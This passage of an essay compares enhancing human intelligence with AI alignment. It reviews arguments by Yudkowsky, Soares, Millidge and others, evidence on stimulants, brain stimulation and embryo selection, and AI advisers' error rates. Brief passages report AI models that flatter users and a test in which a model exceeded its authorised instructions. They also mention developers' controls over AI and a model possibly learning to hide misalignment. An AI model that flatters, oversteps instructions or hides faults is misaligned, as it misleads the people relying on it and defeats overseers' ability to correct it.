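Yudkowsky and Soares believe that alignment has a solution, but that today's researchers can't tell a real one from a convincing mistake. They compare these researchers to alchemists, who sincerely thought they were learning to turn lead into gold. Scientists normally discover such errors when an experiment fails, but nobody would survive a failed attempt at superintelligence to learn from it. Yudkowsky and Soares therefore want people who can get a hard theory right from very little evidence, as Einstein did with general relativity. They think people one or two steps beyond Einstein might catch their own rationalisations so reliably that "whenever they expect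 to succeed, they do succeed".

The plan depends heavily on this hope, but they offer little evidence for it. In 2013, Luke Muehlhauser doubted that rationality keeps improving with IQ at the top of the range. Einstein is a mixed example, since he spent about thirty years on a unified field theory that never worked.

In other ways the plan is modest. The enhanced researchers would only need to be smart enough to design a superintelligence properly, not become one as den Otter wanted to, so they wouldn't have to stay sane while their minds grew a millionfold. Yudkowsky and Soares describe humans as "pre-aligned", meaning that even the smartest people share the basic social motives of everyone else. They think the remaining risk, that the researchers might seize power, is manageable if the researchers are visibly altruistic to begin with, gain intelligence slowly, and work in a well-designed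 institution. They call the plan's prospects very uncertain and recommend looking into several other plans too.

*Enhancing Human Minds for the Alignment Problem*, an appeal to biotechnologists and funders, says that enhanced people who failed at alignment might still design better treaties and laws, and that faster medical progress would weaken the excuse for rushing to build superhuman AI.

Some readers of Yudkowsky's comment thought he had reinvented the AI companies' plan of handing alignment to a smarter successor. One called his version worse, because developers can control an AI in ways that nobody would tolerate for a human. Yudkowsky and Soares answer that an AI able to solve alignment would already be dangerous, and that nobody could check whether its proposals were safe. But ordinary people could hardly check the proposals of someone far smarter than Einstein either. They would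 have to trust the person, so Yudkowsky's plan depends heavily on the claim that humans come pre-aligned.

### Benson-Tilsen's case for smarter people

Tsvi Benson-Tilsen, who works on human enhancement, made a broader argument in *HIA and X-risk part 1* (November 2025). The title refers to human intelligence amplification and existential risk, here the risk that AI destroys humanity. He admits that he had always taken the benefits of amplification for granted, and that he believes in them partly because Yudkowsky does.

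He lists his assumptions in a sequel, *HIA and X-risk part 2*. He assumes that artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI with abilities as broad as a person's, will kill everyone unless someone has solved alignment, which he considers extremely hard. He expects people to keep trying to build AGI unless their reasons for building it disappear or they meet very strong reasons to stop, and he thinks it may arrive within ten years or take many decades. He also assumes that enhancement will be open to everyone, because giving it only to good people would be impractical and ethically fraught.

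Benson-Tilsen's shortest argument borrows the "reversal test" from Bostrom. Making people less intelligent would not lower the risk from AI, and it would be a strange coincidence if the present level of intelligence were the safest one. So making people more intelligent would probably lower the risk. He doesn't claim this is a proof, and the argument would fail if the risk peaks somewhat above the present level of intelligence, as Wei Dai suggested in 2011.

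Benson-Tilsen has better reasons for enhancing human intelligence. Someone trying to build any AGI at all can fail many times and learn from each failure, whereas someone trying to build a safe one may get only one attempt. Intelligence matters most where trial and error is impossible, so more of it should help the careful builders most. Millions of geniuses curing diseases would also make it less tempting to gamble on AI. And since the leaders of AI companies don't want to die, he thinks smarter leaders would be more likely to see the danger and stop.

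A commenter on the sequel doubted the last point because millions of people already have IQs above 145 (estimates in the thread ran from one million to eleven million), and almost none of them is trying to reduce the risk from AI. Ten years earlier they might never have thought about it, but that no longer explains their inaction. The commenter concluded that strategic judgement improves surprisingly little with intelligence. Many of these people may have considered the danger and decided that Benson-Tilsen exaggerates it, in which case even smarter people might reach the same conclusion.

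Benson-Tilsen's sequel collects every reason he could find why enhancement might raise the risk. He doesn't accept all of them, but he says some give him pause. The most troubling is that enhancement speeds up work that is short of ideas. That includes alignment, but also speculative research into new kinds of AI, which is hard to regulate because it doesn't need a giant data centre. Clever newcomers would do less to speed up efforts to persuade politicians to regulate AI, which take time and legwork.

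He adds that many fairly clever people can divide up the work of making AI more capable, while alignment may need a few extraordinary people who can keep all the known obstacles in mind. A programme that gave millions of children a modest boost could therefore advance AI capabilities more than alignment. Those children might also become more capable without becoming wiser, which he compares to giving a three-year-old an adult's strength without an adult's self-control.

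He says little about value drift in either essay and refers readers to his earlier *Overview of strong human intelligence amplification methods*. There he judges drift most likely in brain emulation, because the deep brain structures that shape much of what people care about are more varied than the cortex and so harder to model. Engineers would fill the gaps in their knowledge with whatever seemed to work. Most other methods instead start with a normal human brain and modify it.

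His goal is to create many people with IQs seven standard deviations above average, or 205 on the usual scale. About one person in a trillion would reach that level by chance. He advises against going further because each additional change to the process that makes humans adds risk. This is sensible advice about which method to choose and where to stop, but it doesn't cover how to detect or correct drift.

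### Millidge's case that people are harder to align than machines

The AI researcher Beren Millidge (2025) came to the opposite conclusion in *The Biosingularity Alignment Problem Seems Harder than AI Alignment*. He imagines laboratories that grow eggs and sperm in unlimited numbers, repeatedly select and edit the embryos, and bring them to term in artificial wombs, producing children whose IQs might pass 300. If each child cost $100,000, a very rough guess, a trillion dollars a year would pay for ten million children, about as many as are born in China each year.

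Society would soon depend on these people, so their goals would matter as much as an AI's. Millidge thinks humans are already the worst case. They want power and status, clever sociopaths can plot for years, and power tends to corrupt people who started out decent. Developers also have much more control over an AI than anyone has over a person:

- They know its training data, its learning algorithm and what they reward it for, while nobody knows how the brain learns.
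- They can read its reasoning without its noticing.
- They can control everything it experiences.
- They can pause it, return it to an earlier state, or put copies of it through different tests.
- They can edit its internal workings or train a bad habit out of it.
- They can copy an AI that turns out well, whereas each enhanced person is different and needs aligning separately.

Genetic engineers would have to predict a person's character from their genes. To test a prediction, they would need to raise a child for twenty years, and too few people alive today are at the extremes to show what happens there. Millidge concludes that if people can't align a machine they can stop, copy and edit, they have no hope of aligning enhanced humans.

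Millidge accepts that enhancement would be the better route if human values could exist only in a human brain. But he thinks the morals people most want an AI to have are cultural, and that people pass them on through language, which is why language models learn them so well. He also argues that biology doesn't keep values fixed. Past societies would regard much of what we value today as a disaster, and he sees no reason why the values of enhanced people would stop changing.

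The list of controls is impressive, but the controls help only someone who knows what to look for. Millidge concedes that developers who keep resetting an AI until it no longer seems misaligned may have removed the fault or only trained the AI to hide it. His argument about language has a similar weakness, because an AI can understand ethics well without caring about morality. A clever sociopath learns the same moral language as everyone else and may discuss ethics very well.

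### The charge of inconsistency

Two years earlier, the commenter jdp had argued that anyone who distrusts AI for Soares's reasons should distrust enhanced people too. Soares had written in *AI as a science and three obstacles to alignment strategies* (2023) that the details of a complicated system would probably horrify you if you knew them, and you should be horrified in advance. Jdp took this to mean that nobody should trust a powerful mind they can't take apart and analyse. But nobody can analyse an enhanced human or an upload that way either. Jdp wrote that someone terrified of machines smarter than people could hardly feel safe among people with IQs above 300 who still had ordinary human instincts and cravings for status. Jdp told Soares to stop calling himself a transhumanist.

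The argument shows that Soares needs another reason to trust enhanced people, but it doesn't settle whether to trust both them and neural networks or neither. Jdp leaned towards trusting neural networks, which often keep working when researchers damage part of them, but someone else could accept the same argument and want to ban both.

Soares's side can also draw on experience, since people have known many other people even though they can't analyse their brains. A reader of Yudkowsky's comment argued that a language model may produce kind answers through a process that has nothing to do with kindness, whereas most people who act kindly really are somewhat kind, and modest changes to their brains should preserve that. How much this experience helps depends on how much the enhanced people differ from the people we have known.

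### How far from ordinary humans, and how fast

In *Positives of a future with human capability improvement over an AI future*, a reply to Millidge, the LessWrong writer KH argues that small changes to how a mind is built tend to change its values only slightly. Most people think it very wrong to kill or rob others, so slightly altered people, growing up in slightly altered societies, should mostly think so too. An AI, by contrast, is a new kind of mind that developers create largely from scratch.

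This is a good argument for small changes, but it gets weaker as the changes grow. The IQ of 300 that Millidge discusses is more than thirteen standard deviations above average, nearly twice as far as Benson-Tilsen's goal and even further beyond the "one or two steps" past Einstein. Much of the disagreement comes from picturing people with different degrees of enhancement. In a comment on *Why not to solve alignment by making superintelligent humans*, a reader distinguished the intelligence that helps someone do research from the kind that would let them take over the world, and guessed that human brains could never reach the second. KH also expects limits, because skulls restrict brain size and the gene pool contains only so many variants that raise intelligence.

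Even at the lower level, the evidence about human decency comes from people who live among rough equals. Most of us never find out how we would behave if nobody could stop us. KH's standard is also lower than many readers would accept. According to KH, it would be very bad if enhanced people killed everyone else, but it "would still be a human future".

KH expects enhancement to move slowly enough for parents, scientists and governments to think about each step before taking the next. This holds for genetic changes, which take a generation to show their full effects, but it may not hold for an adult with a powerful implant. A commenter on *Biological superintelligence the holy grail of AI safety* observed that a rapidly improving human, like a self-improving AI, has the problem of keeping the same values through every change.

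Someone whose parents chose their genes has no earlier self to drift away from, so the danger is that they have had the wrong values all along, or that values shift from one generation to the next. An adult with an implant can drift in the way Yudkowsky feared in 2009. For that case, *Aligning Superintelligent Humans* argues that people can steer their own values because they can observe their own minds, and that greater intelligence and better knowledge of neuroscience would make them better at it. It therefore recommends that the implant turn its signals back into ordinary brain activity every few steps, so that the person can keep noticing what they are thinking.

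Depressed people often want to enjoy the things they used to enjoy but can't. One patient got erotic pleasure from an electrode deep in her brain and pressed the button until she neglected everything else. The writer worries more about changes that leave a person fully capable, such as losing empathy for outsiders, than about crippling ones, and admits to having no tools for harmful changes that nobody can predict. Self-observation wouldn't help someone who noticed that they had come to care less about strangers but didn't mind.

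### How many there are, and who can check them

Millidge counts it as an advantage that developers can copy one good AI, while KH prefers many separate people, who grow up in different families and countries with nobody in control of them all. An invented example shows what the choice depends on. Suppose each new mind has a 10 per cent chance of turning out badly. An institute staffed by twenty copies of one AI has a 10 per cent chance that all twenty are bad and a 90 per cent chance that none is. With twenty enhanced people, the chance that at least one is bad is

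1 − 0.9²⁰ ≈ 0.88,

or 88 per cent, but the chance that bad people form a majority is less than one in a million. If a single traitor could secretly build a dangerous AI, the copies would be safer. If the others could stop a traitor, the people would be much safer.

These figures assume that people go wrong independently, which might not be true if they all had the same edited genes or grew up in the same programme. A participant in the discussion of KH's essay suggested handing the future to about ten of their own enhanced clones, with different genes edited in each so that the edits wouldn't give them all the same flaw. The clones would still share any flaws the original had. The same person thought it would be fine if 1 per cent of enhanced people were psychopaths, because the others could deal with them and because psychopaths don't want an AI to kill them either.

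Millidge had asked what anyone would do if 10 per cent of a generation were brilliant sociopaths plotting to take over. A developer can delete a bad AI, but a decent society can't execute people for their character or imprison them for life in case they act on it. His question is hard to answer if the whole generation arrives at once. Another participant expected uptake to be gradual, since the techniques would improve slowly and parents would want different things from them. People would then span every level between ordinary and brilliant, and each group could watch the one slightly above it.

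Yudkowsky and Soares would rather choose the right people from the start, and think humans have some chance of telling kind people from sociopaths. *Aligning Superintelligent Humans* likewise proposes selecting people with long careers of helping others and interviewing their friends and relatives. A commenter there would look above all for people who had kept promises to their own disadvantage when they expected no reward. They feared that someone who was merely kind might decide, after enough enhancement, that the matter in existing people's bodies could support happier beings.

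These tests are sensible for adults, but they can't be given to embryos. If enhancement is genetic, selection has to wait until the children have grown up, and those who fail will still be extremely intelligent. Under Benson-Tilsen's assumption of open access, they would also be free to work for an AI company. The book's supplement describes a carefully chosen team, while his essays describe freely available technology, and arguments that one plan is safe don't apply to the other.

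### The children have to grow up

Millidge estimates that the technology he describes needs another 15 to 30 years. The first children would then need at least 20 years before they contributed much to science, and more time to solve anything, for a total of 40 to 50 years. Others are more hopeful about the first stage. One estimate, in the comments on Benson-Tilsen's sequel, was that $200 million to $1 billion might produce a strong genetic method within five to ten years. But funding can do little to shorten childhood, and a commenter on *New cause area: human intelligence amplification* pointed out in March 2026 that even an enhanced child born that day would not be doing research for 20 to 25 years.

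AI is advancing much faster. The evaluation organisation METR measures an AI's "time horizon", which is how long skilled humans take to do tasks that the AI completes half the time. METR's *Time Horizon 1.1* (January 2026) estimated that this horizon had doubled every 89 days since 2024. In November 2026, METR reported a doubling time of about 3.6 months on mostly software tasks, and time horizons of up to 27 hours for public models on a new, harder set of tasks.

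If that trend continued, the horizon would grow about 5.7-fold (2^(9/3.6)) during a nine-month pregnancy, from 27 hours to roughly 150. By the child's second birthday it would be about 15,500 hours, or nearly eight working years. The last figure is unreliable, because trends like this can break and software is only one kind of work. But the trend would have to slow drastically for a baby conceived now to grow up in time to help.

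Methods that work on adults would avoid the wait for children to grow up, but they may not be powerful enough or ready soon enough. *We have to Upgrade* guessed in 2023 that people were about 15 years from merging their minds with computers and about six from losing control of AI. One commenter put the chance of such an upgrade within 15 years at essentially zero. Another thought the enhancements on offer would let people keep up with AGI for a few weeks or months at most, so their only real use would be to help people make better decisions at the start. A third, who had left neuroscience for AI safety, thought humanity needed about 20 years of delay and that delaying AI was easier than speeding up enhancement.

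Benson-Tilsen responds to the timing problem by arguing that AGI might be decades away, and that if it is, having enhancement ten years sooner would help. This is a fair reason to put some money into enhancement, but after METR's 2026 results it is a much less convincing reason to make it the main plan, and it doesn't help if AGI comes soon.

Yudkowsky and Soares accept this. They write in the supplement that enhancement can't save anyone from a dangerous AI that arrives in 2028 or 2032. They don't expect enhanced researchers to win a race against the AI companies. They want the companies shut down first, so that many of these researchers have years or decades to work on alignment.

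The halt would therefore have to last long enough to develop the technology, raise the children and let them do the work. If these stages took ten, twenty and five years, that would be 35 years. The halt would also have to hold in every country that could train a dangerous AI. If it had a 2 per cent chance of collapsing each year, its chance of lasting 35 years would be 0.98³⁵, or about 49 per cent. At 5 per cent a year, that chance would be about 17 per cent.

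### What the 2026 proposals would buy

In 2026 some people building AI also began asking for a slower pace. Dario Amodei, chief executive of the AI company Anthropic, complained in his June essay *Policy on the AI Exponential* that political institutions move far too slowly for the technology. Axios reported in *Anthropic CEO says government should block dangerous AI* (2026) that he wanted mandatory tests for risks such as biological weapons and loss of control. In July more than 1,100 employees of AI companies signed an open letter, *Pacing the Frontier*, asking the US government to back an international effort to develop tools for deliberately pacing automated AI development.

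Amodei went further in November in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*. He proposed that governments be able to block risky training, and that companies wait perhaps 60 to 90 days before letting a much stronger model help build the next one. He opposes a general pause. A 90-day wait gives evaluators time to test a model, but it is far too short to enhance a new generation of people, which would take a nine-month pregnancy and about twenty years for the children to grow up.

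These measures serve a different plan, in which unenhanced people use a lot of help from AI to make each model safe enough to build the next. Yudkowsky and Soares think that plan will kill everyone. They could still welcome parts of it, because a government that can inspect AI companies and block a training run has some of the powers it needs to enforce a longer halt.

On 30 November, Sam Altman and Greg Brockman of OpenAI proposed limits on AI that could in principle last for decades. AI companies would agree on how far AI may exceed human ability, and pass each limit only after showing that their safeguards are adequate. If nobody could show that, the limit would stay in place, possibly long enough for children to grow up. But Altman and Brockman expect the limits to move, and the companies that would have to agree all have a strong incentive to find their own safeguards adequate. The limits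 would also have to be low enough to halt development before AI could escape human control.

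## What people can change in themselves in 2026, and what AI advice is worth

A halt long enough for enhanced children to grow up would achieve little if nobody knew how to enhance them. Dai, Benson-Tilsen and Yudkowsky all had in mind gains far larger than anyone can buy in 2026. The older advice to wait for an AI depends on the AI knowing more about a proposed change than doctors do. Recent trials, and recent tests of AI models, give some idea of how far off such gains and such an AI are.

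### Stimulants in healthy adults

Stimulants are the enhancement most people could try. *Beyond attention* (2026) cites a global survey in which 14 per cent of people had taken drugs such as methylphenidate (Ritalin) in the past year to think better, up from 5 per cent in 2015. Estimates for the United States range from 2.1 to 58.7 per cent, depending on whom the researchers asked, so no single figure is very reliable.

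In *Methylphenidate (Ritalin) does not improve exam performance in an experimental setting*, Sambeth, Toth and Blokland (2025) gave 75 healthy students 35 minutes to study four short texts, on subjects such as Norse settlements and naval warfare, and a 60-question exam the next day. One group took 20 mg of methylphenidate before studying, another took it before the exam, and a third took only placebos.

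The placebo group averaged 37.8 out of 72 points, the group that took the drug before studying averaged 39.4, and the group that took it before the exam averaged 40.9. Differences of that size can easily arise by chance. The researchers concluded that the drug does not help, and their Bayesian analysis also favoured no effect. But the title slightly overstates the result. Based on the published standard errors, the 95 per cent confidence interval for the largest difference runs from about 1.6 points worse to 7.8 points better. A transformative effect is therefore very unlikely, but a modest gain is still possible.

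In the laboratory, the drug most consistently improves working memory and processing speed. According to *Central nervous system stimulants in recreational and medical use*, a 2025 review, stimulants help people with low scores most, which suggests that they help weak performers rather than everyone. Sambeth and colleagues looked for that pattern in the 60 students whose memory scores they still had, but did not find it.

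Modafinil, the wakefulness drug, has clearer effects on people who are short of sleep. *Sleep deprivation*, a 2026 review, describes an experiment in which 400 mg reduced the loss of working memory after 36 hours awake. This restores an ability the person had the day before. The review also warns of headaches, nausea and overconfidence in one's own thinking. Overconfidence is a problem in an enhancer because the person taking it usually judges whether it worked.

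Some clinicians are more enthusiastic. *Multidisciplinary cognitive performance optimization for mission-critical decision makers* (2025) recommends considering stimulants in nearly every case, and concludes that the benefits typically outweigh the risks for healthy people who need to perform at their best. The recommendation is based on clinical experience rather than a trial, and the benefits listed are mainly less fatigue, better sustained attention and greater speed. A tired surgeon might value these a great deal, but they won't correct a researcher's misunderstanding of a problem.

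Part of the effect may come from wanting to do the work. *The Dark Side of "Smart Drugs"* (2025) describes research by Volkow and colleagues in which methylphenidate made students more interested in monotonous tasks such as mathematical exercises. That is close to the steady motivation Yudkowsky hoped for in 1996, but it also means the drug changes what people want to do, at least for a few hours. *Beyond attention* reports that methylphenidate also made healthy adults less dishonest. Someone who took the drug to concentrate hadn't asked to become more honest, even if few people would object. If a drug for concentration can improve moral behaviour, another might worsen it, and the person taking it might not notice.

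The effects of a single dose wear off within hours. In the exam trial, the drug kept heart rate and blood pressure higher than the placebo did. Other researchers have linked methylphenidate to heart problems, abuse, psychosis, depression and suicidal thoughts. Long, heavy use of methamphetamine, a more dangerous stimulant, can persistently damage the dopamine system and impair thinking. Algernon's Law predicts modest gains with side effects like these, but a simpler explanation is that the drugs are not very powerful.

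### Currents through the scalp

Transcranial electrical stimulation passes a weak current between electrodes on the head. It needs no surgery, and the user can take the electrodes off. *Neurotechnology for enhancing human operation of robotic and semi-autonomous systems*, a 2025 review, traces much of the interest to US Air Force research. In a 2013 study, people training to operate remote systems who got 30 minutes of stimulation did 25 per cent better than a control group on a visual search task.

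That would be a large gain if it carried over to other work, but later results are mixed. An April 2026 editorial, *Cognitive enhancement by brain stimulation techniques*, highlights an experiment by Honma and Nomura in which healthy adults remembered events better after a delay if the current had reached the front and the side of the brain at the same time. In *Training-induced cognitive coupling emerges under sham but not active transcranial electrical stimulation*, Jiang, Guo and colleagues (2026) gave 55 healthy older adults ten 20-minute sessions of real or fake stimulation, combined with mental training. The training effect named in the title appeared only in the people who got the fake current. In a group this small, that could be chance, or the current may have interfered with something training would have achieved alone.

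*Feasibility and tolerability of combining 6 Hz transcranial alternating current stimulation* (2026) followed ten older adults with mild cognitive impairment through five daily sessions of stimulation at a fairly strong 3.2 milliamps. Participants reported mild side effects in 67 per cent of sessions, moderate ones in 23 per cent and severe ones in none. On a task that measures self-control of eye movements, their errors improved more than those of ten people who had received fake stimulation in another trial, but their reaction times did not benefit. These patients were trying to recover an ability, and five days is too short to reveal the slow changes that Yudkowsky worried about.

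The published effects are on particular tasks. Someone who gets better at spotting targets on a screen has not necessarily become better at anything else, and a plan to produce researchers beyond Einstein depends on broader improvement.

### Implants for people who have lost an ability

Brain–computer interfaces are the most dramatic of today's technologies. Neuralink, which Elon Musk founded in 2016, put its first implant into Noland Arbaugh. The journalist Ashlee Vance explains in *The Merge* that the device lets Arbaugh move a cursor by thought. Arbaugh credits it with helping him find work.

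Neuralink's *Clinical Trials* lists one active trial for controlling computers and robotic arms, open to people with quadriplegia, and another for turning thoughts into words, open to people with severe speech impairment. A trial for people with severe vision loss is planned, following an implant in a blind cat. All three aim to restore abilities lost to illness or injury, and none is designed to test whether an implant makes a healthy person smarter.

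The implant can cause the harms of brain surgery and some specific to the device. Neuralink disclosed in 2024 that some of the implant's fine threads had pulled out of Arbaugh's brain in the weeks after surgery. Its engineers changed the software to recover the lost performance. Removing the implant requires a second operation.

The limit on acceptable risk that applied to an AI veto, *B*/(*B* + *H*), also explains why patients come first. Suppose a bad outcome takes away 40 good years. For a paralysed woman who would gain the equivalent of 10, the limit is 10/50, or 20 per cent. For a healthy woman who would gain 0.2, it is 0.2/40.2, or about 0.5 per cent. An operation with a 2 per cent risk is therefore acceptable for the paralysed woman but not for the healthy one. These figures are invented, but any procedure will look worse for healthy people until it offers them much more or becomes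 much safer.

### Choosing an embryo by its predicted intelligence

Embryo selection is the only one of these methods that companies openly sell as a way to have more intelligent children. Parents choose which of several possible children to have, and nobody's mind changes, so it isn't self-modification. It matters here because Dai and Benson-Tilsen wanted to use genetics to produce the enhanced researchers.

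Some genetic tests are very reliable. *What Genetic Testing Can (and Cannot) Do* (Porneso, 2026) gives the examples of tests for extra chromosomes, which doctors can detect ten weeks into a pregnancy, and tests for single-gene diseases such as sickle cell anaemia. Intelligence depends on thousands of genetic variants with tiny effects, so companies add up the effects into a "polygenic score". Nucleus Genomics, a startup that sells such scores, offers predictions about height, eye colour "and even intelligence", according to CBS News' *A fertility start-up offering embryo testing* (2026).

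Radar Digital's *Nucleus Genomics offers embryo selection by estimated IQ* (2026) reports that Nucleus's model projects a difference of 14.3 IQ points among ten embryos. If that is the gap between the highest and the lowest, parents who pick the best embryo gain only about half of it, because an embryo chosen without the test would on average fall in the middle.

The arithmetic also shows how good the score has to be. Embryos of the same parents differ less than unrelated people do, and their scores spread about 1/√2 times as widely. The best of ten normally lies 1.54 standard deviations above their average. If a difference of one standard deviation in the score goes with a difference of *r* standard deviations in intelligence, the expected gain is

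1.54 × (1/√2) × *r* × 15 ≈ 16.3*r* IQ points.

A gain of about 7 points therefore needs an *r* of roughly 0.44 within families. Gwern's *Embryo selection* estimates that the best score available in 2016 gave a gain of about 3 points, equivalent to an *r* of 0.18, and that tests that read common variants have an upper limit of about 9 points. So the technology may have improved a lot in ten years. But all these numbers come from models, not from testing children whose parents chose them this way.

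Even if the projection is right, selection would raise a child's chance of scoring higher than a sibling conceived without it only from 50 per cent to about 69 per cent. This assumes that siblings' IQs correlate at 0.5, a conventional figure, so that they vary around the family average with a standard deviation of 10.6 points. ESHRE, the European fertility specialists' society, is objecting to this uncertainty when it calls individual predictions highly unreliable, although the scores carry real information about groups.

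*Science fictions are outpacing science facts for polygenic embryo selection* likewise argues that selection has limited use for traits that vary continuously. It grants that choosing the embryo with the lowest risk of a disease might cut that risk by nearly half for some conditions. But choosing among ten embryos with any plausible polygenic score would fall far short of Benson-Tilsen's goal of 105 IQ points above average.

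Editing the embryo could in principle go further, because it doesn't depend on the variants the parents have. D'Agostino (2026), in *Optimized Offspring*, describes its effects on the species as unclear. In the best-known case, the Chinese scientist He Jiankui announced in 2018 the birth of twin girls whose embryos he had edited to make them resistant to HIV, not to raise their intelligence. The girls cannot undo the change and may pass it on to their children.

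### How often models guess

If the available changes are weak and the evidence about them is patchy, a good adviser would already be useful. It would have to know a lot and admit when it did not know. The testing firm Artificial Analysis (2025) measures both by asking AI models factual questions on many subjects. It defines the "hallucination rate" as wrong answers divided by wrong answers plus refusals, which is how often a model guesses wrongly instead of admitting ignorance on the questions it fails to get right.

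The rate varies widely among the leading models. Artificial Analysis' *Gemini 4 Carbon is the new #1* (2026) puts it at 4 per cent for Google's Gemini 4 Argon, 11 per cent for Gemini 4 Carbon, and 50 per cent for both Anthropic's Claude Opus 5.5 and OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra. In November, Artificial Analysis' *OpenAI has the #2 model in the Intelligence Index* (2026) put it at 59 per cent for the newer GPT-6.2 Astra.

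A rate of 50 per cent does not mean that half of a model's answers are wrong, since it leaves out everything the model gets right. The firm also publishes a net score, which is the percentage of right answers minus the percentage of wrong ones. Combining the two gives the full breakdown, rounded to whole numbers:

| Model | Right | Wrong | No answer | Right when it answers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
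| Gemini 4 Argon | 48% | 2% | 50% | 96% |
| Gemini 4 Carbon | 58% | 5% | 37% | 93% |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 65% | 17% | 17% | 79% |

Opus gives the most correct answers of the three but is also the most likely to mislead. That may be acceptable for a crossword, but a person deciding on an irreversible operation would probably rather have Argon decline to answer. A low rate isn't enough by itself, though. Artificial Analysis's leaderboard lists a small model, LFM3-1.7B, at only 8 per cent, but a model can achieve that by declining nearly every question. The leaderboard also lists Carbon at 4 per cent at medium effort and 11 per cent at high effort, so users can't assume that more thinking lowers the rate.

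The difference becomes serious for someone planning a series of changes, as Yudkowsky's enhanced people would. Suppose they ask a model ten questions it cannot answer, and whether it guesses on one question is independent of whether it guesses on the others. The chance that it answers "I don't know" to all ten is 0.96¹⁰, or 66 per cent, at Argon's rate. At GPT-6.2 Astra's rate, the chance is 0.41¹⁰, or about one in 7,400.

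A test of factual recall doesn't measure medical judgement, and a model might guess more or less often about drugs than about history. Users also have trouble finding out how reliable a model is. Fortune (2026) compared archived copies of OpenAI's launch announcement for GPT-6 Astra and found that the company's own hallucination figure had dropped from 4.2 to 2 per cent during the day. OpenAI said it had made fixes so that the numbers reflected its best estimate of the available model. Both figures are far below the independent 50 per cent, probably because the tests count different things. Someone who read only the announcement could easily conclude that the model almost never makes things up.

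AI advice that leaves out important facts can be as harmful as advice that invents them. For example, an AI could describe the benefits of an implant accurately but mislead a patient by not mentioning that it requires a second operation. GPT-6.2 Sol, the cheaper model that OpenAI released with GPT-6.2 Astra, scored 14 points lower than its predecessor on a test of software questions because it omitted key facts more often.

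### Advice that agrees too easily

People usually ask for advice about an enhancement they already want. Developers train models partly on what users like, which can reward them for agreeing. In April 2025 OpenAI withdrew an update to the model behind ChatGPT because it had made the model too flattering.

Flattery can remove most of the value of an otherwise good adviser. Take again the man who could wait ten years, at a cost of 1 good year, for an AI that would cut his risk of serious harm from 5 per cent to 1. To do that, it has to approve harmless changes about five times as often as harmful ones. It might, for example, approve 94 per cent of the harmless ones and 18 per cent of the harmful ones:

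(0.05 × 0.18) / (0.05 × 0.18 + 0.95 × 0.94) ≈ 0.01.

Now suppose that the AI tends to tell him what he wants to hear, and so approves half of the changes it would otherwise have refused. It then approves 97 per cent of the harmless changes and 59 per cent of the harmful ones, and the risk that an approved change is harmful rises to about 3.1 per cent. With 40 good years at stake, the advice saves him 0.019 × 40, or about 0.8 good years, which is no longer enough to justify the wait. He would be unlikely to notice the problem, because the AI would approve almost every change he asked about, and most would turn out fine.

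He could guard against this by asking for the case against the change, or by not revealing which answer he hoped for, but neither helps if he has already made up his mind.

### Why a capable adviser is not yet a Friendly AI

If developers built a model that never guessed or flattered its users, it would be an excellent adviser but not yet a Friendly AI in Yudkowsky's 2001 sense. Accurate answers today do not guarantee that a model's goals would stay good as it became more capable.

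Developers test behaviour as well as knowledge. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra* announcement calls it the company's "most aligned model" and describes a test of whether a model will exceed its instructions when a task is difficult or impossible. The previous model, without the safeguards it has in normal use, went beyond the authorised target 48 per cent of the time, and Astra never did. This is a real improvement in the kind of restraint an adviser needs, but it doesn't rule out failures. A model that passed 100 tries in a row, for instance, could still have a true failure rate of about 3 per cent. The test also covers only one version of the model, so it can't show what a much more capable successor would do with power over people who want to modify their own minds.

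This may not matter much for advice alone. A person can compare an AI's advice with another model's or show it to a doctor, so people can get some benefit from an AI trained on the medical literature without waiting for a Friendly AI.

Even perfect recall of the existing evidence would not let an AI predict what a new implant would do to a healthy person's loyalties if nobody had tried it. The transhumanists who wanted to wait were imagining an AI that understood brains well enough to predict the result without a trial, and tests of factual recall don't measure that ability. For most of the changes people can make in 2026, good experiments are scarcer than the intelligence to interpret them. AI could help by designing better trials, but people would still have to volunteer for them.

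### The checks people already have

Human institutions already do part of what an AI veto was supposed to do. A medical ethics committee approved the methylphenidate exam trial. The researchers turned away applicants with mental or physical disorders, obtained written consent, used an ordinary medical dose and measured the volunteers' blood pressure before and after.

Drug regulators such as the US Food and Drug Administration require companies to show that a drug is safe and effective for a particular condition before selling it. Ordinary memory does not count as a condition, so companies have little reason to pay for large enhancement trials. This helps to explain why the evidence in healthy people comes from groups of 55 or 75. Once a regulator has approved a drug for patients, doctors can often prescribe it for other purposes, and students can get it from friends.

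The American Society for Reproductive Medicine (ASRM, 2025) announced in December 2025 that polygenic screening of embryos was not ready for clinical use, even to avoid disease. In its report, ASRM adds that doctors should not use the screening to select nonmedical traits such as intelligence. ACMG, which represents American medical geneticists, had concluded in 2024 that the practice "has moved too fast with too little evidence".

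Companies sell the tests anyway. In September 2026 an American advertising watchdog, the NAD, found that Nucleus had overstated the accuracy of its predictions, including those for IQ. *NAD recommends Nucleus Genomics modify embryo screening ad claims* (The Biotech Times, 2026) reports that the watchdog recommended changes and the company planned to appeal. These bodies act more like advisers than holders of a veto. Nucleus can contest the ruling and parents can disregard the doctors, so their judgements don't bind everyone, whether right or wrong. Eugene Leitl complained in 2002 that the Sysop would leave no room for such disagreement.

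Stricter rules can fail too. A Chinese court jailed He Jiankui in 2019 after finding that his team had forged the ethics approval. His sentence may deter other scientists, but it came too late for the children born from the embryos he edited. An AI that controlled the equipment could have stopped him beforehand, and so could a laboratory supervisor who checked the paperwork.

Human review is weakest against the danger that Yudkowsky and Suber described, a long series of steps that are each acceptable on their own. A committee judges one study at a time. If a man joins a drug trial, buys a stimulator two years later and eventually gets an implant, no committee is responsible for assessing their combined effect on him. Most trials also record heart rates, test scores and headaches but not whether the volunteers still care about the same things. *Beyond attention* is unusual because its researchers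 measured honesty. Even without a superintelligence, committees could routinely ask for such measurements and for interviews with the volunteers' friends before and after a trial.
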